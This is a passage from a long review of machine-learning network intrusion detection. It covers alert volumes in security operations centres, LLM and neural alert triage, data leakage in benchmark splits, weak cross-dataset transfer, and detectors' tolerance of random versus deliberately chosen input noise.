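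Rule writers face the same trade-off as people who set thresholds. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for security operations centres, found that rules based on generalised characteristics significantly increase analysts' workload. So using rules to catch the variants that Cannady wanted a neural network to catch also means more work for analysts.

### How many alarms analysts face

Axelsson's inputs were informed guesses. The Illinois data suggest that his figure of two intrusions a day was too high for successful attacks and far too low for attempts. Yang and colleagues found only 11 successful attacks in a little over four years, but 3.9 million alerts about failed attempts in the last 20 months of that period. The precision of the centre's alerts is therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed ones count too.

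The centre received more alerts than its staff could review. It received about 134,000 a day until August 2020, and about 24,000 a day after it improved its rules and began blocking some attackers automatically. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the later alerts, which left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine. At one minute per alert, each member would have needed about 25 hours a day. On the day someone used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency, one of the 24,921 alerts concerned the mining.

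This was a single research centre with an unusually open computer network, so it probably attracted more scanning than a typical company. But other organisations also report more alerts than they can handle. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day. Two-thirds of teams can't keep up, and in many organisations nearly half of alerts are never investigated. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in one week at a company, from just six rules in one of its several security tools.

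Low precision may also make people worse at judging alarms. Axelsson had to rely on research in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. In a later security experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), described in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), people practised on simulated alarms before judging a new set in which 32% were real. Those who had practised with 52% real alarms caught more threats and mistook fewer false alarms for real ones than those who had practised with 12%.

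Not all practitioners see false alarms as their main problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites an interview study by Kokulu and colleagues in which analysts complained less about false alarms than about management that cared about metrics when analysts needed usable tools. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues report that analysts in other interviews attributed most so-called false positives to benign triggers. Someone who thinks the tool was right to report an event may not call the alert false.

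### Combining alarms

One reply to the base-rate argument is that an operator doesn't have to act on every alarm. Responding to each one is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead.

A second piece of evidence can greatly improve precision. Suppose two detectors examine Axelsson's million records, each with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the operator sees only the records that both flag. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 18 of the 20 malicious records and only one harmless record. Precision rises from 2% to 95%, but the operator misses one more malicious record. In practice, errors are often related. A hired tester's scan would probably set off both detectors, and a faulty program can set off the same detector all day.

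Risk-based alerting, which Uetz and colleagues tested, is meant to allow for this. It scores each alert by the severity of the rule that triggered it, the number of recent alerts from the same machine, the number of different rules behind those alerts, how rare the alert is and whether it recurs at regular intervals. An attack with several steps is more likely to set off several rules than a misconfigured program is, though the program may set off one rule thousands of times. The method needs no training data. Across eight datasets from one company and four test environments, it ranked alerts with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone.

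That is a large improvement, but analysts would still have many false alerts to check. With 15,000 false alerts, an average of 1,200 would rank above a randomly chosen real alert at an AUC of 0.92, compared with 4,200 at an AUC of 0.72. An attack often produces several alerts, so an analyst working down the list may find one of them sooner.

Grouping alarms can help a neural network as much as it can help a set of rules. This weakens the argument that low precision makes learned detectors useless, but it gives no reason to prefer them to rules.

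### Learning to sort alarms

Proponents have also applied learning at a later stage, to sort the alerts that other tools raise. This task is narrower, as Sommer and Paxson advised, and analysts' past decisions provide labelled examples of both real and false alarms. Attacks also make up a larger share of alerts than of raw records, if the original tools work well.

DeepCASE is a neural network that examines the events leading up to each alert and groups alerts with similar histories, so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. DeepCASE is less useful at a new site, where analysts have not yet labelled any groups, and an attacker might be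 able to mislead it by inserting extra events.

Ndichu and colleagues found that neural networks offer little advantage over tree ensembles for alerts that consist of a table of features, unless the sequence of events or the links between machines matter. Only a few of the 87 main studies they reviewed tested a system in a working operations centre. The benefits of learned triage are plausible, but few organisations have shown them in daily use.

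Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can also read an alert and its context and judge whether it matters. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports good results on small test sets. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised every real attack and 46 of 50 false alarms, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised only 32 of the false alarms. In another, GPT-5 recognised all 30 false alarms and four of the five real attacks. Even Claude missed 8% of the false alarms, which would amount to about 1,100 a day at the Illinois centre.

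A more realistic test gave worse results. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model received each alert with up to 25 of the underlying events and context such as the user's role and normal working hours. It cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught no longer reached analysts, and the overall detection rate fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

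Practitioners seem aware of this danger. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for routine work such as writing reports but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they delegated more to the models, their worry shifted from false alarms to missed attacks.

No method of sorting alerts can detect an attack that raised no alert. In four of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois centre, the monitor raised no alert about the attack itself. Users, other tools or outside parties discovered these four attacks.

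### Why sound tests are hard

Sommer and Paxson thought that testing an anomaly detector properly was harder than building it. Organisations rarely share real traffic, for privacy reasons, and simulated traffic lacks much of the variety that causes false alarms. Attackers also adapt to a detector once they know how it works, so a test on old attacks can't show how well it will detect people trying to evade it. The next section covers further flaws in the public benchmarks.

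Their remedy was for researchers to examine individual results and find out why a detector raised each false alarm and missed each attack. Researchers should also find out why its correct answers were correct, because a detector can be right for a bad reason. Rules need testing too, but an expert can read a rule and see what it will match. Testing matters more for a neural network because it is the "black box" that worried Cannady.

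Public datasets usually label traffic as either harmless or hostile, with no separate category for failed attacks or benign triggers. In the Illinois study, Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained to treat these two as hostile may produce even more irrelevant alerts. Labelling them harmless is no better, because the model would then learn to accept activity that looks just like an attack. The researchers recommend separate labels for successful attacks, failed attacks and benign triggers, and tests in which as few as 0.01% of the examples are real attacks.

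## The case that faulty data and tests hide what learning can do

One view is that bad experiments can produce both the near-perfect scores cited by proponents of learned detectors and the failures to catch most new attacks cited by sceptics. A test that is too easy can make a poor detector look good, while wrong labels, or training data that lack something the test requires, can make a good detector look useless. In these cases, the scores don't establish what learned detectors can do.

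In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of this view, though they focused mostly on scores that are too high. They described ten pitfalls and found at least three in each of 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where a model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, affected 73%. Only four of the papers were about network intrusion detection, so these figures describe security research in general. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, and all 49 authors who answered a survey accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall.

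Arp and colleagues also re-examined Kitsune, the group of autoencoders described in the first section. Its developers had recorded 119 minutes of traffic from three computers and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai malware began to spread. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a simple rule that counts packets over ten seconds and flags any count outside the usual range. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%.

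The rule did so well because the attack was easy to spot. The packet rate changed sharply when it started, and all harmless activity seemed to stop. In practice, an infection would probably account for a tiny share of the traffic. Arp and colleagues argued that such easy data can't justify a complex model, not that Kitsune was useless or that counting packets would stop Mirai. Such data also can't show whether Kitsune would beat the rule on a harder attack.

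### How leakage works

Leakage is a form of data snooping in which the training data contains information about the test data. In intrusion detection, it often happens because one attack campaign produces thousands of similar flows.

Suppose an attacker's program tries 3,000 passwords on a server. Each attempt opens a new connection, so the monitor records 3,000 flows, nearly all with about 14 packets over about two seconds. A researcher shuffles the dataset and puts 70% of the flows in the training set and 30% in the test set. About 2,100 of the password attempts end up in training and 900 in the test. The model learns to classify flows with 14 packets in two seconds as attacks, and it detects all 900.

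The detection rate is 100%, but the model has only recognised the rest of an attack it was partly trained on. The next attacker's program might send 22 packets in five seconds, and the test doesn't show whether the model would detect that.

Even small campaigns leak between training and test data, because a random 70/30 split puts all *n* flows of a campaign in the test set with probability 0.3ⁿ, or about six in a million for ten flows. Ten-fold cross-validation has the same problem. It tests on each tenth of the data after training on the other nine, so about 2,700 of the password attempts would be in training each time. Harmless traffic can leak in the same way, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be on another day.

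Removing exact copies helps only a little. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) reports a dataset in which about a fifth of the 2.54 million rows repeated the features of another row. Identical rows were kept on the same side of the split, but the paper acknowledges that closely related flows could still fall on both sides. In the password example, a 2.01-second flow is not an exact copy of a 2.00-second flow, but it reveals just as much.

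Researchers have known about the problem for years and still use random splits. Cannady's 1998 experiment used one. Bouke and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-validation allowed flows from the same campaign into both training and test sets, which inflated the scores. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) found that random splits still recur in work on industrial control systems, even though consecutive sensor readings are often nearly identical.

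### Keeping each campaign together

The remedy is to train the model on every campaign except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each campaign. Campos (2026) compared this method with random splits in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*.

Campos used four public datasets of flow records. UNSW-NB15 is from 2015 and contains nine types of attack. CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018 come from different computer networks attacked with largely the same tools. The fourth is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 from *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). Liu, Engelen and colleagues made it after finding errors in how the original's makers staged the attacks, calculated the features and labelled the flows.

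On random splits, Campos easily reproduced the scores in earlier papers. A random forest that only had to separate attacks from harmless traffic reached an F1 of 0.983 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017.

On the held-out campaigns, Campos tested random forests and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, but no neural networks. The datasets don't identify campaigns, so Campos sometimes treated all of a day's attacks of one type as a campaign. The table gives each model's best result on the three CIC datasets.

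| Dataset | Model | F1 | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 0.519 | 81% | 38% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.596 | 80% | 47% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | Random forest | 0.905 | 92% | 89% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | XGBoost | 0.949 | 99% | 91% |
| CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 0.767 | 87% | 69% |
| CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 0.580 | 90% | 43% |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.596, and the better model missed more than half of the attack flows. Campos attributes the drop to leakage in the random splits. Leakage is probably an important cause, but several other things changed between the two tests.

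Campos didn't run XGBoost on the random splits, so the closest comparison is the random forest's drop from 0.997 to 0.519, though its settings also changed. The forest used the default settings on the random splits, while on the held-out campaigns Campos limited the depth of its trees and trained it on fewer harmless flows. The F1 ranged from 0.289 to 0.519 across the four depths. Picking the best depth after seeing the test results is another pitfall that Arp and colleagues describe, so even the lower scores in the table are slightly too high.

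The held-out test was also harder because it included attack tools and types that were missing from the training data. CIC-IDS2017 has five campaigns of denial-of-service attacks, which try to make a service unavailable. Each used a different tool, so leaving one out removes every example of that tool from the training data. The dataset has only one botnet campaign, and Campos apparently kept it in this test, so the model had to detect a botnet without having seen one. The drop from 0.997 therefore combines the effect of removing leaked information with the effect of unfamiliar attacks. Measuring leakage alone would require a second campaign with the same tool in the training data.

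Holding out campaigns didn't always lower scores much. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its detection rate and the share of harmless flows it doesn't flag, was still 99.3%. Campos held out four groups in turn, but every type of attack in that dataset appears in all four, so the training data always included similar attacks.

### When the task makes a detector look worse

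The same random forest had a balanced accuracy of only 38.2% on UNSW-NB15 when it had to name the type of attack. This figure is an average over all the types. Many of the errors were confusions between attacks, such as calling a denial-of-service flow an "exploit". An operator who only needs an alarm would mind this much less than a missed attack.

Campos then trained a separate detector for each type of attack, in line with Sommer and Paxson's advice to narrow the task. On UNSW-NB15, the detection rate was above 95% for all but one type. On CIC-IDS2018, the detection rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target, rose from 0.2% to 68.4% with XGBoost. The data contained enough information to find most of these attacks, so the 0.2% rate was due more to the task than to a limit on what the model could learn.

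Still, only about half of the specialised detector's alarms were correct, even though these attacks made up more than a quarter of the flows. Its precision would be much lower in real traffic, where these attacks are much rarer.

### Did better labels raise the scores?

The most striking support for the third view comes from the corrected dataset. Still tested on held-out campaigns, XGBoost's F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.949, and the share of attack flows it missed fell from 53% to 9%. Campos takes this as evidence that flaws in the original data made the models generalise worse. That is plausible, but the corrected data differed from the original in more than their labels.

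Campos kept only the successful attacks from the corrected version. Pekar and Jozsa (2024) explain in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* that an earlier correction had marked attack flows as "attempted" if the attack needed a payload and the flow didn't contain one. Such a flow may look like any other short connection, so removing it makes the test easier even if its original label was right. Arp and colleagues warn against cleaning data with information that a detector in real use wouldn't have, and such a detector can't set aside the failed attacks before it scores them. At the Illinois centre described in the previous section, failed attacks caused far more alerts than successful ones.

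The corrected data also gave the models another example of port scanning, a very common attack in which an attacker probes machines for open services. CIC-IDS2017 includes a large port scan on a Friday. Pekar and Jozsa found that a different correction of the dataset also labels about 64,000 of Thursday's flows as port scans, while the original labels none of Thursday's flows that way. A model trained on the original and tested on Friday's scan may therefore have learned from Thursday's flows that scanning is harmless.

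Campos's counts fit this explanation. Campos merged port scans with infiltration attacks, and the merged class grew from 158,840 flows in two campaigns to 230,869 flows in three. When XGBoost had to name the attack, it identified none of this class's flows in the original data and most of them in the corrected data. This improvement is a real benefit of better labels, but it comes partly from turning an unfamiliar attack into a familiar one. The merged class also makes up 46% of the attack flows in the corrected data, up from 29%, so it has a large effect on the overall score.

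Liu and colleagues had also rebuilt the flow records, which changed the features. The code they published with their paper, *CNS2022 Code* (2022), includes scripts for testing the effect of the labelling errors alone. Running the held-out-campaign test on two versions of the data that differ only in their labels would show how much of the gain from 0.596 to 0.949 came from the labels.

Correcting a dataset doesn't always change a model's score. Pekar and Jozsa's random forest scored consistently well on five versions of CIC-IDS2017, including the original. The errors could still matter, because if both the training and test sets label a port scan as harmless, a model is marked correct for repeating the mistake. Pekar and Jozsa warn that good performance can hide flaws in the data.

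### Why neural networks are affected too

Campos's results come from tree ensembles, but leakage doesn't depend on the type of model. A neural network, or any other model flexible enough to learn that 14 packets in two seconds means an attack, will score higher when the test contains more of the same flows.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested four models, two of them neural networks, on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data after removing 384,774 flows that were duplicates or had contradictory labels. On a random split, with thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 1%, all four detected at least 99.9% of attack flows. Zaro then trained three of the models on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested them on the rest.

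| Model | Detection rate, random split | Detection rate, split by time |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% |

The neural network's performance fell the most. The share of attack flows it missed rose from about 0.1% to 3.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. Even these results may overstate performance, because splitting the data by time can leave the first part of an attack campaign in the training data and the rest in the test data.

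Test data can leak into training in another way when a neural network reads sequences. Such a model often receives a sliding window of consecutive flows. If the window holds 20 flows and moves one flow at a time, neighbouring windows share 19 flows. When one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the model has already seen 95% of the test example. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes a detector that avoids this overlap by moving the window forward 20 flows at a time, but two separate windows can still come from the same campaign.

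The size of the effect varies widely. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) used 126 recordings of attacks on smart devices. Splitting the data randomly instead of keeping each recording together raised the detection rate of LightGBM, another gradient boosting program, by up to 14 percentage points. With the recordings kept together and only traffic behaviour as input, a neural network had an average F1 of 92.55%, almost the same as LightGBM's 92.58%. So removing this leakage didn't put the neural network at a disadvantage. However, both models' scores varied by about eight points between splits, so any single split is a poor guide.

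*Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It compares random splits of CIC-IDS2017 with splits that keep together all flows with the same addresses, ports and protocol. With the grouped splits, the random forest's average F1 rose slightly, from 0.769 to 0.778, and that of a neural network that included a transformer rose from 0.53 to 0.55 under matched conditions. But this grouping doesn't keep an attack campaign together. A password-guessing program normally uses a new port on its own machine for each connection, so 3,000 attempts would count as thousands of separate groups.

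### Poor transfer between datasets

Preventing leakage makes a score more believable, but it doesn't make the detector better. Campos also trained models on one of the two original CIC datasets and tested them on the other, which rules out leakage between campaigns. The models included AdaBoost, an older boosting method. These are the results for separating attacks from harmless traffic:

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | F1 | Precision | Detection rate |
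|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 0.517 | 87.7% | 36.7% |
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.776 | 89.7% | 68.3% |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.381 | 99.6% | 23.5% |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 0.430 | 32.5% | 63.3% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.459 | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 0.274 | 25.6% | 29.5% |

The best of these detectors missed almost a third of the attack flows, even though the attackers used largely the same tools in both years. The models trained on the 2018 data also raised many false alarms. For XGBoost, about three in four alarms were false.

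Some of Campos's other transfer scores make the models look much better than they are. When XGBoost identified attack types after training on the 2018 data, it had an F1 of 0.813 but a balanced accuracy of only 28.6%. The F1 can hide missed attacks here because about 80% of the flows in the 2017 data are harmless.

The random forest reached an F1 of 0.776 on the 2018 data after training on the 2017 data, about the same as its 0.767 on held-out campaigns within the 2018 data. For this model, switching to another computer network seems to have hurt performance little more than switching to a new campaign. XGBoost, whichever year it was trained on, did much worse on the other year's data than on held-out campaigns.

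Someone who holds the third view could reply that Campos used the original, uncorrected versions of both datasets. The models trained on the 2017 data, for example, had probably learned that Thursday's port scan was harmless. This objection is fair, but cleaner data don't remove every failure. Zaro found that detectors trained on the corrected 2017 data still missed many attacks of types they hadn't been trained on, even on the same computer network.

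The direct test would be to train on one corrected dataset and test on the other. Campos left out the corrected 2018 version because its 63 million flows needed too much storage and computing power. If transfer between the corrected versions were much better, it would support the view that faulty data had hidden what the models could do. If transfer were still poor, labelling errors would be a much less convincing explanation, and the models would more likely have learned traits of one network that don't hold on another.

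## Does a detector tolerate noisy inputs?

Cannady wrote in 1998 that a neural network could analyse distorted data, but didn't test the claim. Researchers have since added noise to the inputs of trained detectors. In some tests the noise did almost no harm, but in one it cut a detector's detections by nearly half. Much of the effect depends on how the errors in different inputs relate to one another, which can be shown with a single neuron.

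### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and an attack produces a weighted sum 1 above the alarm threshold. Each input has a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.2. An error of 0.2 in one input changes the sum by only 0.02.

If the errors are independent, some raise the total and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. The variances add, so the variance of the total is 100 × 0.1² × 0.2² = 0.04, and its standard deviation is 0.2. The neuron misses the attack only if the errors lower the total by more than five standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, this happens about once in 3.5 million cases.

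This is a good reason to expect tolerance, but the tolerance comes from averaging, so a handwritten rule that added up the same 100 measurements would tolerate the errors equally well.

The result also depends heavily on independence. If all 100 inputs have the same error, nothing cancels. An error of 0.2 in every input changes the total by 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.0, so the standard deviation is 2.0 and the margin of 1 is only half of it. The neuron then misses the attack about 31% of the time. Even a weak correlation does a lot of damage:

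| Errors in the 100 inputs | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of missing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.00003% |
| Correlation of 0.1 between every pair | 0.66 | 6.5% |
| Identical | 2.00 | 31% |

Correlated errors are harmful when they push the score in the same direction. If half of the weights were −0.1 instead of 0.1, identical errors would cancel.

### One slow link disturbs many features

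Errors in traffic records often share a cause. A slow link, for example, lengthens a flow's duration and the gaps between its packets, and lowers its packets and bytes per second. Some of these features are defined in terms of others. Zaro checked eight formulas that link the features in CIC-IDS2017, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration, and all eight held for every clean test flow. An error in the duration therefore spreads to every feature calculated from it.

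Suppose 20 of the neuron's 100 inputs measure timing and share one error, while the other 80 have independent errors. The standard deviation of the total is then 0.44, and the neuron misses about one attack in 90 instead of one in 3.5 million.

Delays also tend to shift timing in one direction, because a delay never makes a packet arrive early. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) studies models that use patterns in encrypted traffic to guess which website a person is visiting. In one test, the researchers added a random delay of up to 20 milliseconds to each gap between cells, the small units in which the Tor anonymity service sends data. The delays averaged only 10 milliseconds, but over 5,000 cells they added about 50 seconds. That total would vary by only about 0.4 seconds from one visit to the next, because the random differences between delays mostly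 cancelled.

How much noise hurt a model depended on the model's inputs. A neural network that used only the direction of each cell lost about 0.03 of its detection rate, and even that loss came from cutting off the end of the longer recordings. Models that relied on timing were much more sensitive to noise.

A bad connection can change traffic features other than timing, such as the TCP window size, which sets how much data the other machine may send. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) compares traffic from the same applications on a stable 100-megabit link and on a 10-megabit link with about 200 milliseconds of delay and some packet loss. The distribution of window sizes differed markedly between the two links. For a detector that had learned typical window sizes on the good link, ordinary traffic on the bad one would look unusual.

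Neural networks can cope with moderate disturbance. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026), adding 25 milliseconds of jitter (random variation in delay) lowered the F1 of a neural network for encrypted traffic by only 0.025. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) tests a similar classifier by duplicating packets at random, as a crude imitation of retransmission. When each packet had a 20% chance of being duplicated, accuracy fell by at most 1.46 percentage points, because the original packets were all still present and in order. Both models classify ordinary encrypted traffic, so these results are only indirect evidence about detecting attacks.

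*Tracing the Chain* (2026) describes a neural network that detects intruders who hide behind a chain of intermediate machines. The network checks whether the traffic entering a machine matches the traffic leaving it. Its performance collapsed under severe timing jitter, but added data did much less harm. The evidence for this type of intrusion lies largely in the timing, so jitter leaves the model with little else to use.

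### Random changes and chosen changes

The same neuron shows why tolerance of random noise gives little protection against an opponent. If every input moves up or down by 0.2 at random, the standard deviation of the total is 0.2, and the neuron almost always still detects the attack. If an opponent moves every input by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by 2.0. That is twice the margin, so changes of just over 0.1 would be enough to hide the attack.

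With equal weights, the effect of independent random changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the effect of chosen changes grows in proportion to that number. Chosen changes have 10 times the effect of random ones with 100 inputs and 100 times the effect with 10,000. They also work when some weights are negative, because each input can move in whichever direction lowers the score. A random error that is the same in every input would partly cancel in that case, and half the time it would raise the score.

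Zaro compared random and chosen changes of equal maximum size on the four models from the previous section, one of them a transformer designed for tables of features. The table shows the detection rate after changes of 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations in each altered feature. For chosen changes, it gives the lowest rate Zaro found by searching.

| Model | Random, 0.2 | Chosen, 0.2 | Random, 0.5 | Chosen, 0.5 |
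|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 96.7% | 18.7% |
| Transformer | 99.7% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 66.7% |

The random changes were substantial, because Zaro measured them on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.5 standard deviations multiplies or divides a typical feature by about five. The convolutional neural network still detected 96.7% of the attack flows under random changes, but only 18.7% when the changes were chosen deliberately. The tree ensembles withstood both kinds of change. Zaro suspects that they relied on features that the test did not change, but didn't check this.

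The random test is encouraging for neural networks, but its conditions were favourable. Zaro changed only 42 of the 82 features, so the models still had clean values for the other 40. More than two-thirds of the test flows came from denial-of-service attacks, which a model can easily tell from harmless traffic once it has trained on them. Only attack flows received noise, so the test didn't measure whether noisy harmless traffic would set off more false alarms.

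The random changes were also independent of one another, so most of the altered flows broke the formulas that link the features. For example, a flow's byte rate might not match its duration. For the chosen changes, Zaro recalculated the linked features and got nearly the same detection rates. Zaro reports no such check for the random changes, where it matters more because errors that fit the formulas would have been correlated.

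### Training with added noise

A designer who expects noisy inputs can add noise to the training data. For a model that only computes a weighted sum, it is easy to calculate what this does. Write x for the inputs, w for their weights, y for the target and e for independent errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average squared error on the noisy inputs is:

average of (y − Σw(x + e))² = (y − Σwx)² + σ² × Σw²

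The first term on the right is the error on the clean example. The second is a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights, so training now favours smaller weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) calls this a well-known result. In linear regression, adding noise is exactly equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that penalises squared weights directly.

Bishop extended the result to neural networks in 1995. As *Quantum machine learning* (2017) explains, training a neural network to minimise squared error on slightly noisy inputs is approximately the same as training it on clean inputs with a Tikhonov regularisation penalty. The penalty applies to the slope of the output rather than to a single weight, because a network's sensitivity to an input varies between examples. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) says such penalties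 favour smooth functions. If the slope is gentle, a small error in an input changes the score only a little.

For the neuron with 100 inputs, the penalty is 0.2² × 100 × 0.1² = 0.04, the same as the variance calculated earlier. Suppose all 100 inputs measure the same thing, and training could instead give one of them a weight of 10 and ignore the others. Both solutions would produce the same scores on clean data. But the penalty for the second is 0.2² × 10² = 4, which is 100 times as large, so training with noise would spread the weight across the inputs.

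Spreading the weight helps only against independent errors. The weights add up to 10 in both solutions, so an error common to all the inputs shifts both totals by the same amount. A designer preparing a model for a slow link has to add the kind of noise that such a link causes.

*A-THENA* (2026) trains an intrusion detector for smart devices on traffic with altered timestamps, random packet drops and inserted packets. One of the alterations speeds up or slows down the traffic, so the timing features change together. Another is much less realistic. It adds noise to the packets' bytes with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The byte that identifies the protocol is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, so noise of this size could easily turn one into the other. Such noise may still be useful for penalising the detector's sensitivity to changes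 in its input, even if real packets seldom contain it.

The main drawback of training with noise is that the model also becomes less sensitive to real differences. In a linear model with one input, the best weight shrinks to v / (v + σ²) of its original value, where v is the variance of the clean input and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When σ is 0.2, an input with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 96% of its weight, but an input with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps only 20%, even if its small variations perfectly separate attacks from normal traffic.

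Choosing how much noise to add also takes work. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) points out that each new noise level requires recalculating the model's response to the training data in the neural networks it studies. A direct penalty on sensitivity only requires rescaling quantities that are already available.

### A small amount of noise can hide most of the evidence

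Bouke and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests of random noise, although on a tree ensemble. They used 250,000 flows from CIC-IDS2017, 150,000 from CIC-IDS2018, 200,000 from UNSW-NB15 and 22,544 from NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset. Attacks made up between 7% (UNSW-NB15) and 57% (NSL-KDD) of the flows. They removed addresses, port numbers and timestamps so that the models couldn't rely on them.

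They then condensed each flow into 7 to 12 features, most of which were entropies, or measures of variety. The entropy of packet sizes in one direction is ½ ln(2πes²), where s is the standard deviation of the sizes. It is low for a scanner that sends nearly identical packets and usually higher for a person browsing the web.

The researchers trained LightGBM on clean features. At test time, they added independent, normally distributed noise to each feature, with a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 25% of that feature's standard deviation in the training data.

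| Dataset | Detection rate, clean | With 5% noise | With 25% noise | Weighted F1, clean | With 5% noise | With 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 97.7% | 83.9% | 74.2% | 0.978 | 0.891 | 0.813 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 98.6% | 52.1% | 36.0% | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.786 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 38.2% | 23.4% | 31.2% | 0.719 | 0.636 | 0.597 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 79.0% | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.943 |

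On CIC-IDS2017, 5% noise cut the detection rate from 98.6% to 52.1%, but the weighted F1, which mostly reflects the harmless flows, fell only from 0.965 to 0.855. The paper gives no false alarm rate under noise, but it can be estimated from these two figures at about 5%, compared with 4.2% on clean data. The noise mainly made attacks look harmless. A lower threshold would catch only some of the missed attacks, since the AUC also fell, from 0.996 to 0.811.

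The detection rate can also be misleading. On CIC-IDS2018, it rose from 23.4% to 31.2% as noise increased from 5% to 25%, but the AUC at 25% noise was 0.497, no better than guessing. The weighted F1 implies that the model also flagged about 30% of harmless flows, so it caught attacks only because it flagged so much traffic overall.

Noise did less damage on UNSW-NB15, although 5% noise still raised the share of missed attacks from 1.1% to 13.4%. Time-to-live values, which limit how many routers a packet can pass through, may be part of the reason. In this dataset, the value in packets from the sender separates attacks from harmless traffic with an AUC of 0.989 on its own, and one of the features in the noise test is based on time-to-live values. Classes this far apart can remain distinguishable despite a lot of noise, but the gap comes from how the researchers built the test network, and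 a real attacker's packets may not show it.

Bouke and colleagues conclude that their models for the two CIC datasets depend on fine differences that the noise erases. One feature, which compares the packet sizes in the two directions, illustrates how this could happen. Its maximum is about 0.693, and in CIC-IDS2017, 41% of attack flows and 58% of harmless flows lie within 0.001 of that maximum. Suppose a tree splits flows at 0.692 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Almost half of the flows at the maximum will then drop below 0.692 and go down the wrong branch.

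If this feature changed by 0.01, the output of a neuron with a moderate weight on it would hardly change. The result for LightGBM therefore doesn't apply directly to neural networks, although a neural network can also learn to respond sharply to small differences if they matter in its training data. Bouke and colleagues trained three neural networks for another comparison but report no noise tests on them.

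### A comparable test of neural networks

*BGA* (2026) comes closest to an equivalent test. It uses records of normal operation and four types of attack from a gas pipeline's control system. One model reads each sequence in both directions with long short-term memory, then applies attention, the mechanism behind transformers. The other model, BGA, adds a gate that can weaken noisy parts of the internal signal by multiplying them by learned values between 0 and 1. The researchers added normally distributed noise to the scaled inputs.

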